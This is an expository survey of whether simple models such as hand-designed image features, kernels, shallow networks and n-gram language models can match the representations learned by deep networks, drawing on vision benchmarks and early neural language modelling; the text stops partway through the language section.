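# Can simple models learn the representations that deep networks learn?

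## Distributed representations, simple models and what "the same" means

A deep network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of stages called layers. A training procedure uses examples to find the numbers that govern each layer. Between input and output, the network produces intermediate descriptions of the input, called representations. Each is a long list of numbers, one per processing unit. A representation is distributed when each item corresponds to a pattern over many units and each unit helps describe many items.

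Representations of this kind underlie today's image recognisers and language models, but they are hard to check because a single unit rarely stands for anything a person could name. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) quotes Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it. This difficulty is why people are interested in simpler models. If a model that people can read could learn the same representations as a deep network, a hospital or a court could use it instead and check its reasons. Otherwise, people have to study the opaque network after training and hope they have understood it.

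### Local and distributed codes

Objects that differ in shape, colour and size, with four possible values for each attribute, come in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 kinds. A local code gives each kind its own unit, so a huge yellow star switches on only one of the 64 units. A distributed code can represent the same kinds with twelve units, one for each value of each attribute. The huge yellow star switches on three of them ("huge", "yellow" and "star"), and all sixteen kinds of yellow object switch on the "yellow" unit.

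The distributed code's ability to handle new objects matters more than its saving in units. Suppose a learner predicts an object's price by adding up one weight for each active unit. With the local code, it must see all 64 kinds of object, because each sale changes only the weight for the kind sold. With the distributed code, ten well-chosen sales are enough, provided that each attribute adds its own amount to the price. The first sale sets a baseline, and each of the other nine differs from it in a single attribute. The learner can then predict prices for the 54 kinds it hasn't seen.

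The idea in this form goes back to *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), which illustrates it with apes. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. In a network whose patterns for the two animals overlap, this happens without any extra rule, because the new connection strengths that record the fact about chimpanzees also act on the pattern for gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections weaken the link between liking onions and the part of the pattern that all apes share, but keep the link to the part unique to chimpanzees.

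Hinton and colleagues also described a task that such a code cannot handle. Suppose an alarm should ring for red circles and blue squares but stay silent for red squares and blue circles, whatever their size. No set of weights on the twelve units can produce this behavior. The weights for "red" and "circle" must add up to more than the alarm's threshold, and so must those for "blue" and "square", so the four weights must total more than twice the threshold. But the weights for "red" and "square" must add up to no more than the threshold, and so must those for "blue" and "circle", so the same four weights must total at most twice the threshold. A local code avoids this problem, and a distributed code can avoid it with added units for the combinations that matter, such as "red and circle". People can seldom say in advance which combinations a task will require, so Hinton and colleagues concluded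 that it is better to look for a learning procedure that finds them.

Whoever designed the twelve-unit code already knew what the attributes were, but nobody has a complete list of attributes for photographs or sentences.

Not every distributed code is useful. Six on/off units can number 64 objects in binary, with each unit on for 32 of them. But if the numbering is arbitrary, a weighted sum of the units generally can't pick out the yellow objects, and what a network learns about one object carries over to others only by chance. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) therefore distinguishes composition from superposition. In composition, independent features such as colour and shape combine to describe an object. In superposition, a network represents more features or items than it has units. The two compete for the same capacity, but a network can mix them when only a few features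 are present at a time. Some of its units then respond to several unrelated features, which is one reason people learn so little from inspecting units one at a time.

In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) restated the case for distributed codes in deep learning as a counting argument. A method that assigns each input to one cluster needs on the order of N parameters to distinguish N regions of the input space. N units that can each be on or off independently can distinguish up to 2ᴺ regions, so twelve units allow up to 4,096 patterns, compared with twelve for twelve clusters. Their list of methods with this property includes models with a single learned layer as well as deep networks, so a distributed representation does not require depth. It remains open which distributed representations a shallow or fixed method can produce.

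### Networks, linear classifiers and kernels

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function, for instance one that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The units between input and output are called hidden units, and a network with several layers of them is deep. Training starts from small random weights. Each training step runs an example through the network, measures the error, for instance as E = ½ Σ (target − output)², and moves each weight w slightly in the direction that lowers E. The change in w is −η ∂E/∂w, where η is a small number called the learning rate.

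Training data doesn't specify the correct output for a hidden unit. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, showed how to compute the derivative without one. A hidden unit's error signal is the sum of the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, with the total then multiplied by the slope of the hidden unit's response. The method is called backpropagation because it works backward from the output, layer by layer. Training is end-to-end when all layers adjust at once to reduce a single final error.

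*Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) gave an early example of what hidden units can learn from such training. Elman trained a network to read sentences word by word, from a vocabulary of 23 items, and predict the next word. The input code was local, so it did not mark words as nouns or plurals. The hidden units still learned to encode grammatical relations and the nesting of clauses, which help with this prediction.

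A linear classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the input's features and picks the class with the highest score. The last layer of a deep network for classifying images is usually a linear classifier, applied to features that the earlier layers have learned.

A kernel method dispenses with an explicit list of features. It compares a new input x with every training example xᵢ through a similarity function K and adds up the weighted results:

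f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Training sets the weights aᵢ. A common choice of K is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²), which is near 1 when two inputs almost coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate controlled by σ. Bengio and colleagues objected that such a method generalises mostly by interpolating between neighbours. If many factors interact to determine the right answer, the number of its ups and downs can grow exponentially with the number of factors, and the method needs examples that cover them all. The objection doesn't apply if the distance between inputs already reflects how much they differ in meaning. Bengio and colleagues noted that using a kernel method on top of learned features amounts to learning the kernel.

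Much of the evidence on images comes from two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. They fall into ten classes, such as aeroplane, cat and truck, so random guessing scores 10%. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. In 2012 a deep network cut the best top-five error rate on ImageNet from 26.1% to 15.3%. This measure counts an answer as wrong only if the right class is not among the model's five best guesses. The difference in size affects which methods people can test, because a kernel method that compares every training image with every other makes 2.5 billion comparisons on CIFAR-10 and about 1.4 trillion on ImageNet.

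### Four kinds of simple model

Four kinds of model are considered simple in this literature, in different respects. Hand-designed features are measurements of the input that people specify in advance and that training on the task doesn't change, such as edge directions in each patch of an image or word counts in a document. A linear classifier usually maps these features to the output. Shallow models learn their features, but have at most one learned nonlinear layer between input and output. A fixed kernel is a similarity function that someone chooses before training and that doesn't change during training.

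Human-interpretable models are models whose workings a person can follow. Bau gives two families from the 1980s. A decision tree applies a series of tests, each on one variable, and ambulance crews memorise one for sorting casualties. A generalised additive model predicts by adding separate curves, one for each variable, y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …, so a reader can see how age affects predicted income by looking at the curve for age.

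Only this last kind is simple for a person to understand. A kernel predictor on CIFAR-10 may add up 50,000 comparisons to label a single picture, and a shallow network can have many thousands of hidden units. Mathematicians find both easier to analyse than deep networks, which helps theory, but a doctor could not check either by reading it. Trees and additive models work best when there are few input variables and each is meaningful on its own, such as age rather than the brightness of one pixel.

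Representations also differ in how readable they are. Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, call a representation human-interpretable if each dimension has a specific meaning, and merely decodable if the dimensions are obscure but some procedure can recover the symbols it encodes from the whole. Even if a simple model matches a deep network's representation, that representation may be only decodable.

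### Three senses of "the same"

A simple model might match a deep network in accuracy, input-output function, or internal representation. Equal accuracy is a weak requirement, because it means only that both models get the same share of test cases right. Two classifiers that score 90% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images each make 1,000 mistakes, and if those mistakes are on different images, the classifiers disagree on 2,000 images. Models with the same input-output function give the same answer to every input, including the inputs they get wrong.

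Networks that compute the same function can differ internally, as two small examples from Rumelhart and colleagues show. Both networks compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each has a single hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output. The researchers set network A's weights by hand and trained network B for 558 passes through the four possible inputs.

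| Inputs | Output of both networks | Hidden unit in A | Hidden unit in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | off | on |
| 0, 1 | 1 | off | off |
| 1, 0 | 1 | off | off |
| 1, 1 | 0 | on | off |

The two networks are equally accurate, and they compute the same function if we round B's output to 0 or 1. But no input activates both hidden units, because A's unit detects when both inputs are present and B's detects when both are absent.

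How similar A's and B's representations are depends on which differences one ignores. No rescaling or shifting of A's hidden unit turns it into B's. But if the representation includes the two inputs as well as the hidden unit, a weighted sum converts one into the other, because B's unit always equals 1 − x₁ − x₂ plus A's. Anyone who compares representations must therefore first decide which transformations leave a representation "the same". *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys many measures that differ in which transformations they ignore.

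Training the same network repeatedly can also produce different internal representations. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network several times to tell a T from a C in any position and at four rotations. In some runs, the hidden units learned to detect the protruding stem of the T. In others, each unit switched off whenever the letter touched its patch of the image. The C is more compact, so it turned off 20 units while the T turned off 21, and the network used this difference to tell them apart. We can't fairly expect a simple model to resemble a trained network more closely than a second run of the same network does.

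Differences in output are a safer basis for inferring things about representations than agreement is. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models give different answers, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes only from the final classification layer. Agreement on a test set doesn't even show that two models compute the same function, since they can agree on easy inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones.

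Which sense matters depends on the purpose. A hospital replacing an opaque system needs a model that is as accurate on its patients, but the model doesn't have to reproduce the old system's mistakes. A simple model used to predict what the network will do has to compute the same function. One used to explain how the network arrives at its answers has to match the network's representation too.

### The positions in dispute

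Some researchers think a model needs depth and end-to-end training to learn representations like those of deep networks. Bengio and colleagues argued that depth helps because later layers can reuse what earlier layers compute and build more abstract features from it, and that for some families of functions a deep network can be exponentially smaller than one with too few layers. If modeling images and text requires functions of this kind, shallow models and fixed kernels should fall short however carefully people tune them.

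Other researchers emphasize feature learning, in which training changes which aspects of the input a model responds to, and argue that it is not unique to neural networks. Their main example is the recursive feature machine, a kernel method that revises its similarity function as it learns. If they are right, a fixed kernel should perform worse than a deep network on many tasks, but a kernel that learns features would not necessarily do so.

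The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that accurate interpretable models often exist and that people seldom look hard enough for them. Her claim is about accuracy, so it would still hold if these models computed a different function from the deep network's and represented the input differently.

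## The record in vision: hand-designed image features

Until 2012, the best image-recognition systems used hand-designed features, and only their final classifier learned from labelled examples. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) attributes most of the measurable progress of the preceding dozen years to better hand-designed features.

### From image patches to a linear classifier

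A program first cuts the image into overlapping patches. Chatfield and colleagues doubled the size of each image, took a patch every three pixels, and repeated this at seven scales, so each image gave many thousands of patches.

The program then describes each patch by the edges in it, usually with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). SIFT computes the gradient at every pixel, which is the direction in which brightness rises fastest and how steeply it rises. It divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid of cells and adds up the strength of the gradients in each of eight directions within each cell, giving 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. Gradients are differences in brightness, so lightening the whole picture by a constant amount doesn't change them. Because SIFT sums the gradients over each cell, shifting an edge by a pixel within its cell changes the 128 numbers very little. HOG (histograms of oriented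 gradients) sums gradients in the same way over a larger window, such as one containing a whole pedestrian, and adjusts each cell for the contrast around it.

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, loosely compare both descriptors to cells in V1, the first area of the primate visual cortex. Recognition in the brain happens several stages later, which they take as a hint that useful features might also need several stages.

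Pictures of different sizes have different numbers of patches, but a linear classifier needs a list of fixed length. Visual words, an idea borrowed from text analysis, solve this. A clustering program sorts the descriptors from the training images into groups, often a few thousand, and the centre of each group becomes a "word". For a new picture, the program replaces every descriptor with the nearest word and counts how often each word occurs. The counts don't record where in the picture the patches were, much as word counts in text don't record word order. They also give a patch that closely matches its word the same weight as one that barely matches.

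Fisher vectors keep some of the information that this rounding destroys. For each visual word k, the method stores a centre μₖ, a spread σₖ and a weight πₖ, the share of training descriptors that the word accounts for. A descriptor l can belong partly to several words, and γₖ(l) is the degree, between 0 and 1, to which it belongs to word k. In the form that Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) give in *Analyzing Classifiers*, every coordinate of the descriptor then contributes two numbers for each word:

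u = γₖ(l) · (l − μₖ) / (σₖ √πₖ)

v = γₖ(l) · [(l − μₖ)² / σₖ² − 1] / √(2πₖ)

The program averages each of these over all patches in the picture. If we ignore the weights, a descriptor one spread above the centre counts as 1 in the first average and 0 in the second, and one exactly on the centre counts as 0 and −1. The first average therefore measures the direction in which this picture's patches differ from the typical patch of their kind, and the second measures whether they are more or less scattered than usual.

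Chatfield and colleagues compressed each SIFT descriptor from 128 numbers to 80 by keeping the combinations of those numbers that vary most, and used 256 visual words. They represented each image by two averages for each word and coordinate, which gives 2 × 256 × 80 = 40,960 numbers. They then replaced each number with the square root of its absolute value, keeping its sign, which damps the large entries. Finally, they scaled the list to length one.

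These numbers still don't encode where anything is in the image. A spatial pyramid adds some of that information by computing separate Fisher vectors for the whole image, three bands and four quarters. Joined end to end, the eight vectors contain 327,680 numbers. Chatfield and colleagues instead appended each patch's horizontal and vertical position to its descriptor. This reduced the vector to 2 × 256 × 82 = 41,984 numbers and hardly changed accuracy.

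The last stage is a linear classifier for each class, usually a support vector machine, whose weights are trained to separate pictures with the object from pictures without it by a clear margin. Labels affect only these weights. Clustering produces the visual words from data without using labels, and the classifier's errors don't change the SIFT features. If two breeds of dog differ in a way that gradient histograms don't capture clearly, the system cannot correct this.

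A Fisher vector is a fully distributed representation, so by the counting argument of Bengio and colleagues it can make an enormous number of distinctions. The record in vision is therefore evidence about whether people could design a distributed code that makes the right ones.

### Templates, parts and the PASCAL plateau

Object detection means finding where an object is in a picture, such as a dog, which is harder than saying that the picture contains one. The standard test was PASCAL VOC, an annual contest with photographs of twenty kinds of object. A detector has to draw a box around each object, and the box counts as correct only if it overlaps enough with a box that a person drew.

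The leading design was the deformable part model. It has a coarse HOG template for the whole object, called the root, and finer ones for its parts, which can move relative to the whole. In the version that Parikh and Zitnick (2011) used in *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, the score of a candidate window is

s = Σᵢ max₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ŝᵢ(x, y) − (aᵢΔx + bᵢΔy + cᵢΔx² + dᵢΔy²)]

Here ŝᵢ(x, y) measures how well template i matches at position (x, y), and Δx and Δy are the distances from the part's usual position. Parikh and Zitnick started training with a = b = 0 and c = d = 0.3. With these values, a part that is two units to the side and one unit up gets a penalty of 0.3 × (4 + 1) = 1.5. A raised arm can still count as an arm if it matches its template well enough to outweigh the penalty for its unusual position.

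Results on PASCAL are given as average precision. The detector ranks its boxes for one class by confidence. Each object it finds is scored by the share of boxes that are correct down to that point in the list, and each object it misses scores zero. Average precision is the mean of these scores over all the objects of that class in the test set. If a test set has three cats and the detector finds them at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the average precision is about (1 + 1 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.87. If it never finds the third cat, the average precision falls to (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. Mean average precision is the average over classes. Both measures also work for whole-image classification, with a ranked list of images instead of boxes.

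On the 2010 PASCAL test, the deformable part model reached a mean average precision of 33.4%. The strongest system before deep learning reached 40.4% by combining part models, a second system that labels regions of the image, and cues from the surrounding scene. Girshick and colleagues describe 2010 to 2012 as a plateau, when researchers made small gains by building ensembles and trying minor variants of methods that already worked.

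### Swapping people into the pipeline

During the plateau, it was unclear which stage held these systems back. The computer-vision researchers Devi Parikh and Lawrence Zitnick investigated by replacing individual stages with people, who were far better at recognising realistic pictures than any program of the time. If a system improves greatly when a person takes over one stage, that stage is a bottleneck.

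*The Role of Features, Algorithms and Data in Visual Recognition* (2010), the first of their studies, examined whether people recognise pictures better than machines because they have better learning algorithms, more training data or better features. To test the algorithm alone, they gave people the same feature vectors as the machines, shown as grids of coloured squares so that nobody could tell that a grid came from, say, a picture of a kitchen. After seeing some examples, people sorted new grids into classes. Ten standard classifiers did the same task, over five sets of pictures.

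On these terms, people were always less accurate than the best classifier and about as accurate as a simple one that copies the label of the most similar example. People stopped improving after four to sixteen examples, while the machines continued to improve. Parikh and Zitnick also found that the choice of features contributed more than any other factor to the variation in the machines' scores on every set of pictures except indoor scenes, where the machines did badly under all settings.

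Both machines and people classified the PASCAL pictures much better from attributes than from colour or texture. People had supplied these attributes, such as whether the object is round, is furry or has a head. Parikh and Zitnick warn, however, that someone may call an object furry only after recognising it as a cat, in which case the attribute already depends on knowing the category.

They rightly present the conclusion about features as a hypothesis. Coloured grids are an unnatural way to show people data. On one task, people's accuracy rose from 34% to 50% when the researchers drew the same numbers as a heat map instead of a row of bars, so some of the human weakness may come from the display. The ranking of the three factors also depends on how widely the study varied each one. Training sets stopped at 100 pictures per class, whereas ImageNet has about 1,200. The only neural network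 among the ten classifiers had a single hidden layer of twenty units and took hand-designed features as input. The study could show that features mattered within the existing pipeline, but it did not test an algorithm that learns its features from pixels.

The 2011 study examined the components of a person detector that models the body as a set of movable parts. It used only 150 pictures, 50 from a pedestrian dataset called INRIA and 100 harder ones from PASCAL. For part detection, the researchers cut the pictures into small patches, shuffled them, and asked ten people whether each patch showed a head, torso, arm, hand, leg, foot, some other body part or no person at all. They then fed these answers into the rest of the detector in place of the machine's part detections.

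On the PASCAL pictures, this raised average precision by as much as 0.24, from about 0.46 for the fully automatic system. When people took over the final stage, which removes duplicate boxes and can use the surrounding scene, the gain was up to 0.15. Having people rather than the machine judge the arrangement of the parts made no consistent difference. So the part model's elaborate geometry was good enough, and the system's weakness was in recognizing what a small patch showed.

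A person who labels a patch as a hand draws on a lifetime of seeing hands, so this swap replaces the features, templates and training data at once. Another comparison in the same study tests the features more directly. Parikh and Zitnick showed people pictures without colour, at low resolution, or with only the contrast-adjusted gradients left. Removing colour or lowering resolution barely affected detection, but people did significantly worse with gradients alone, especially on PASCAL. HOG starts from similar gradient information and discards more of it by pooling over cells.

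In *Human-Debugging of Machines*, their short account of both studies, Parikh and Zitnick note that it is hard to give a person the same input as the machine without the person also using what they already know. In the 2011 results, people who saw the whole image did better than every mixture of human and machine stages, so perfecting each stage of the pipeline separately might not have been enough.

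Researchers at the time were asking whether more pictures could make up for weak features. Zhu and colleagues put the question in the title of a 2012 paper, *Do We Need More Training Data or Better Models for Object Detection?* Parikh and Zitnick found that their machines improved with more examples, but after extrapolating from these gains, they doubted that data alone would bring the machines up to the level of people looking at the original pictures.

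### ImageNet and the end of the plateau

The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, was a larger test and gave every team the same training pictures. It used top-five error, which counts a system as wrong only if the picture's label is not among its five guesses, because a photograph may show several things while its label names only one. A picture labelled "dog" may also show a sofa, for example, and five guesses let a system name both. Five random guesses among the 1,000 classes would still miss the label 99.5% of the time.

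The figures up to 2012 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the later ones from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Entry | Features | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (winner) | hand-designed | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (winner) | hand-designed | 25.8% |
| 2012 | ISI (runner-up) | hand-designed, with Fisher vectors | 26.2% |
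| 2012 | SuperVision (winner) | deep network | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (winner) | deep network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (winner) | deep network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet (winner) | deep network | 2.25% |

The SuperVision entry was the network now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 16.4% when trained only on the contest's data; the often-quoted 15.3% is for a version also trained on extra pictures. The best 2012 entry with hand-designed features was no better than the 2011 winner. A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on this task, and in 2015 ResNet became the first winner to do better. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

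According to Girshick and colleagues, participants at the 2012 contest workshop debated how far success in labelling whole pictures would carry over to PASCAL detection. Girshick and colleagues built R-CNN to address that question. It first proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object, using a method that does not depend on the object classes. It stretches or squeezes each region to 227 × 227 pixels, runs it through a network with AlexNet's design, and takes 4,096 numbers from a late layer. A linear classifier for each class then scores those numbers.

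R-CNN can be compared unusually closely with an earlier system from the University of Amsterdam, because both used the same region proposals. The Amsterdam system described each region with SIFT and two colour versions of it, using vocabularies of 4,000 visual words and a four-level spatial pyramid. This produced about 360,000 numbers per region, which went to a nonlinear kernel classifier. The system scored 35.1% on the 2010 PASCAL test. R-CNN scored 50.2% with about a hundredth as many numbers and a simpler classifier, and 53.7% after a further step that corrects the position of the boxes. Because the regions came from the same source, most of the 15-point gain must come from the features.

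Girshick and colleagues also tested which layers accounted for the network's accuracy, using the 2007 edition of PASCAL. They first used the network as trained on ImageNet, with no further training on PASCAL pictures. Features from the last of the five convolutional layers, which apply the same small detectors at every position in the image, scored 44.2%, and the better of the two layers after it scored 46.2%. On the same test, the standard part model scored 33.7%, and a variant that replaced HOG with codes learned from image patches scored 34.3%. Further training on PASCAL pictures raised R-CNN's score to 54.2%. The gain was much larger for the two later layers than for the convolutional ones, which suggests that the convolutional features were already general.

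A deep network was not enough by itself. Girshick and colleagues cite a rival design from the same period that trained a network to predict the boxes directly. It scored 30.5% on the 2007 test, below the part model. When they replaced R-CNN's network with a deeper one of sixteen layers, its score rose from 58.5% to 66.0%, with box correction in both cases.

### Fisher vectors and networks under one protocol

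Contest entries differ in more than their features. Teams that used deep networks also enlarged their training sets with altered copies of each picture, and they could use fast graphics processors. Some of the gap might have come from these practices, which anyone can copy. Chatfield and colleagues tested this on the classification task of the 2007 PASCAL data, which only requires identifying which of twenty kinds of object a picture contains. They used the same linear classifier and the same techniques with both hand-designed and learned features.

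On that data, visual words had reached a mean average precision of 54.5% in 2008, and Fisher vectors had reached 61.7% in 2010. The new experiments gave these results:

| Representation | Numbers per image | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, 512 visual words | 84,000 | 65.4% |
| The same, with cropped and mirrored copies | 84,000 | 68.0% |
| Deep network | 4,096 | 77.0% |
| The same, with cropped and mirrored copies | 4,096 | 79.9% |
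| Deep network with a narrow last layer, same copies | 128 | 78.6% |
| Deep network after fine-tuning, same copies | 4,096 | 82.4% |

Fisher vectors gained 6.3 points over the 2010 result, partly from technical refinements and partly from the altered copies, so the older figures had understated how well the method could work. But the copies helped the network by about as much, so using them with both methods left the gap nearly unchanged. Even without altered copies, a network beat the best Fisher vectors that used them by nine points.

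The size of a representation matters little here. A linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary through the space of features, did better with 128 numbers from the network than with 84,000 from the Fisher vectors. The network must therefore have arranged the pictures so that a flat boundary is nearly enough to separate these classes.

Chatfield and colleagues also concatenated the two representations. If the Fisher vectors had captured something useful that the network missed, the combination should have scored higher than either part. Adding them to a network that scored 80.1% alone left the score at 80.1%, and adding them to the smallest and weakest network raised its score from 77.4% to 78.0%. On these twenty classes, then, the Fisher vectors contained almost nothing a linear classifier could use that a good network didn't already provide.

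The comparison is seriously confounded because all the networks had already trained on the 1.2 million labelled pictures of ImageNet, whereas the Fisher vectors and their visual words came from PASCAL alone, which has about 5,000 training pictures. The choice of pre-training data can affect the score. Chatfield and colleagues list results for another network whose score on the 2012 PASCAL data rose from 78.7% to 82.8% when its designers pre-trained it on 1,512 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000. The experiment therefore compares hand-designed features with features that a network learned from a much larger collection. It doesn't show which method would do better if both had only the 5,000 pictures. Girshick and colleagues trained on ImageNet first because they thought such datasets were too small to train a large network.

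In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the runner-up used Fisher vectors and had the same 1.2 million labelled pictures as the winning deep network, but its error rate was 26.2%, compared with the network's 16.4%. Extra labels can't account for that difference. A large labelled collection may still help a deep network more, because the network can use the labels to revise every layer, while a pipeline with fixed features can use them only to adjust its final weights.

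### What each classifier responds to

On some classes, hand-designed features scored almost as well as a deep network. Bach and colleagues trained a Fisher vector classifier on the 2007 PASCAL data and compared it with a network trained on ImageNet and then on the 2012 PASCAL data. The network led by 72.1% to 60.0% overall and by 76.2% to 42.3% for dogs. But it led by only 81.6% to 80.5% for horses, and the Fisher vectors were slightly ahead for chairs. Bach and colleagues asked whether classifiers with similar scores had also learned to use similar cues.

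They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score for a class and divides it backward through the computation. If one input contributed 3 to a unit's sum and another contributed 1, the first gets three quarters of that unit's share and the second gets one quarter. Every pixel ends up with a share of the score, and these shares form a heatmap of the picture. As a check, the researchers scrambled regions in the order given by the heatmap, and the Fisher vector classifier's score fell faster than when they scrambled regions at random.

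In a picture of a horse, the network's heatmap was on the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's was almost entirely in the bottom left corner, on a small copyright notice. Many of the horse pictures in the collection had one. When the researchers erased the notice, the Fisher vector heatmap changed completely and the network's hardly changed. For boats, where the network led by about six points, the Fisher vector classifier responded mainly to the water below the boat. For sheep, it responded to the texture of the wool and to the grass, while the network responded to the outline of the animal.

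The horse classifiers thus had nearly equal accuracy on the test set but computed different functions, and the Fisher vector classifier would probably do much worse on horse pictures without the copyright notice. Bach and colleagues conclude that Fisher vectors make up for their lack of depth by relying on context. The network's training may also explain some of the difference, because the network learned its features by telling apart the thousand classes of ImageNet, where a notice from one photographer's horse pictures would have helped little.

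## The record in language: word counts and hand-designed features

For decades, counting was the simple method that neural networks had to beat in language. A language model gives a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Speech recognisers, translation systems and spelling correctors took these probabilities from counts of short word sequences in large collections of text. These counts require even less design than gradient histograms, and they stayed competitive with neural networks for longer than one might expect.

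### Estimating and smoothing an n-gram model

An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. With n = 3, the simplest estimate is

P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) = C(w₁ w₂ w₃) / C(w₁ w₂)

where C is the number of times a sequence occurs in the training text. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, illustrates the trouble with this formula. Suppose the phrase "party on" occurs 20 times, once in "party on Stan Chen's birthday" and never before "Tuesday". The formula gives "Stan" a probability of 1/20, which is far too high, and "Tuesday" a probability of zero. A speech recogniser using this model could never output "party on Tuesday", however clearly someone said it.

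Smoothing corrects this by moving some probability from sequences that occurred to sequences that didn't. A formula by the statistician I. J. Good treats a sequence seen r times as if it had occurred (r + 1) · nᵣ₊₁ / nᵣ times, where nᵣ is the number of different sequences seen exactly r times. If 1,000 sequences occur once and 300 occur twice, each sequence seen once gets a reduced count of 2 × 300 / 1,000 = 0.6. Katz smoothing uses these reduced counts for sequences that occurred. For the rest, it backs off to a shorter context, such as predicting the next word from "on" instead of "party on".

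Backing off can also mislead. "Francisco" is a fairly common word, so a model that falls back on word frequency will consider "on Francisco" fairly likely, although "Francisco" hardly ever follows anything but "San". Kneser-Ney smoothing therefore falls back on the number of different words that a word follows. For two-word sequences, one form of it is

P(w | v) = max(C(v w) − D, 0) / C(v) + λ(v) · N(w) / Σ N(w′)

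Here N(w) is the number of different words that come before w in the training text, D is a fixed discount, and λ(v) makes the probabilities add up to one. Chen and Goodman (1999) compared the common smoothing methods and found that a version of Kneser-Ney consistently performed best.

The usual score for a language model is its perplexity on text that it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ))

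Perplexity is the geometric average of 1/P over the words of the test text, where P is the probability the model gives to each word. If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product of 2, 4, 8 and 4 is 256, and the perplexity is its fourth root, 4. A model that gives 100 words equal probabilities of 1/100 has a perplexity of 100. Lower is better, and halving the perplexity saves one bit per word when the model is used for compression. Perplexities are comparable only if the test text and the vocabulary are the same. Like accuracy, perplexity is an average, so two models can have equal perplexities and make quite different predictions.

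### Sparse counts and learned word vectors

A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-word sequences. A text of a billion words contains at most a billion of them, or one in 125,000. Most of the others are nonsense, but many are good English that doesn't appear in the text. Longer sequences would give the model more context, but the text would contain a much smaller fraction of them.

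An n-gram model keeps a separate counter for each word sequence, which makes it a local code. Counts from a sentence about a cat therefore don't improve its predictions for the same sentence about a dog. Smoothing lets the model build new sentences from short sequences in its training data, but the model still treats "cat" and "dog" as no more alike than "cat" and "although".

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, replaced the counters with a distributed representation. Their network stores a vector of 30 to 100 numbers for every word in a vocabulary of about 17,000. To predict a word, it looks up the vectors of the preceding words, joins them into one long list x, and computes a score for every word in the vocabulary:

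y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

The term tanh(d + Hx) is a layer of hidden units, and the optional term Wx connects the word vectors directly to the output. The network converts the scores into probabilities by taking e^y for each word and dividing by the total. Backpropagation adjusts the word vectors together with all the other weights.

Words that play similar roles tend to get similar vectors. The model's output changes smoothly with the vectors, so training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" also raises the probability of "A dog was running in a room" and of many other combinations of similar words. The number of weights grows linearly with the length of the context, while the number of possible sequences grows exponentially.

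The first test used the Brown corpus, a varied collection of English texts with 800,000 words for training.

| Model | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Trigram with simple smoothing | 336 |
| Kneser-Ney n-gram, 4 words of context | 321 |
| Best n-gram with word classes | 312 |
| Network without hidden units | 310 |
| Network with 50 hidden units | 268 |
| Best network, averaged with the simple trigram | 252 |

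The network without hidden units learned its own word vectors but did no better than the best count model. Adding 50 hidden units lowered its perplexity by 14%, so the learned vectors gave an advantage only when the network could combine them nonlinearly. Longer context also helped the network more. Using four preceding words instead of two lowered one network's perplexity from 293 to 279, but lowered the Kneser-Ney model's by only two points.

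The best result is 19% below the best count model's. Bengio and colleagues report a 24% gap because they divide the difference by the network's figure. On 14 million words of Associated Press news, a network averaged with a trigram model reached 109, compared with 117 for the best count model. Training took three weeks on 40 processors and made only five passes through the text, so it is hard to say whether the gap is smaller because the corpus was larger or because the network needed more training.

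All these networks are shallow, so their advantage over counts came from feature learning without depth. Bengio and colleagues also tried fixing the word vectors in advance, using the main directions of variation in counts of how often words occur near each other. This failed, although later work obtained good word embeddings by factorising similar counts.

### Better counts and more text

Count models could also be improved. Goodman combined the main refinements that researchers had proposed but mostly tested one at a time. Among these, skipping models ignore a word of the context, so that "Show Stan a good time" helps to predict the end of "Show John a good time". Caches raise the probability of words that appeared recently in the same text. Sentence mixtures use separate models for different types of sentence.

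Word classes address the cat-and-dog problem directly. A clustering program puts "Tuesday" with the other weekdays, and the model then splits the prediction into two steps:

P(Tuesday | party on) = P(WEEKDAY | party on) × P(Tuesday | party on, WEEKDAY)

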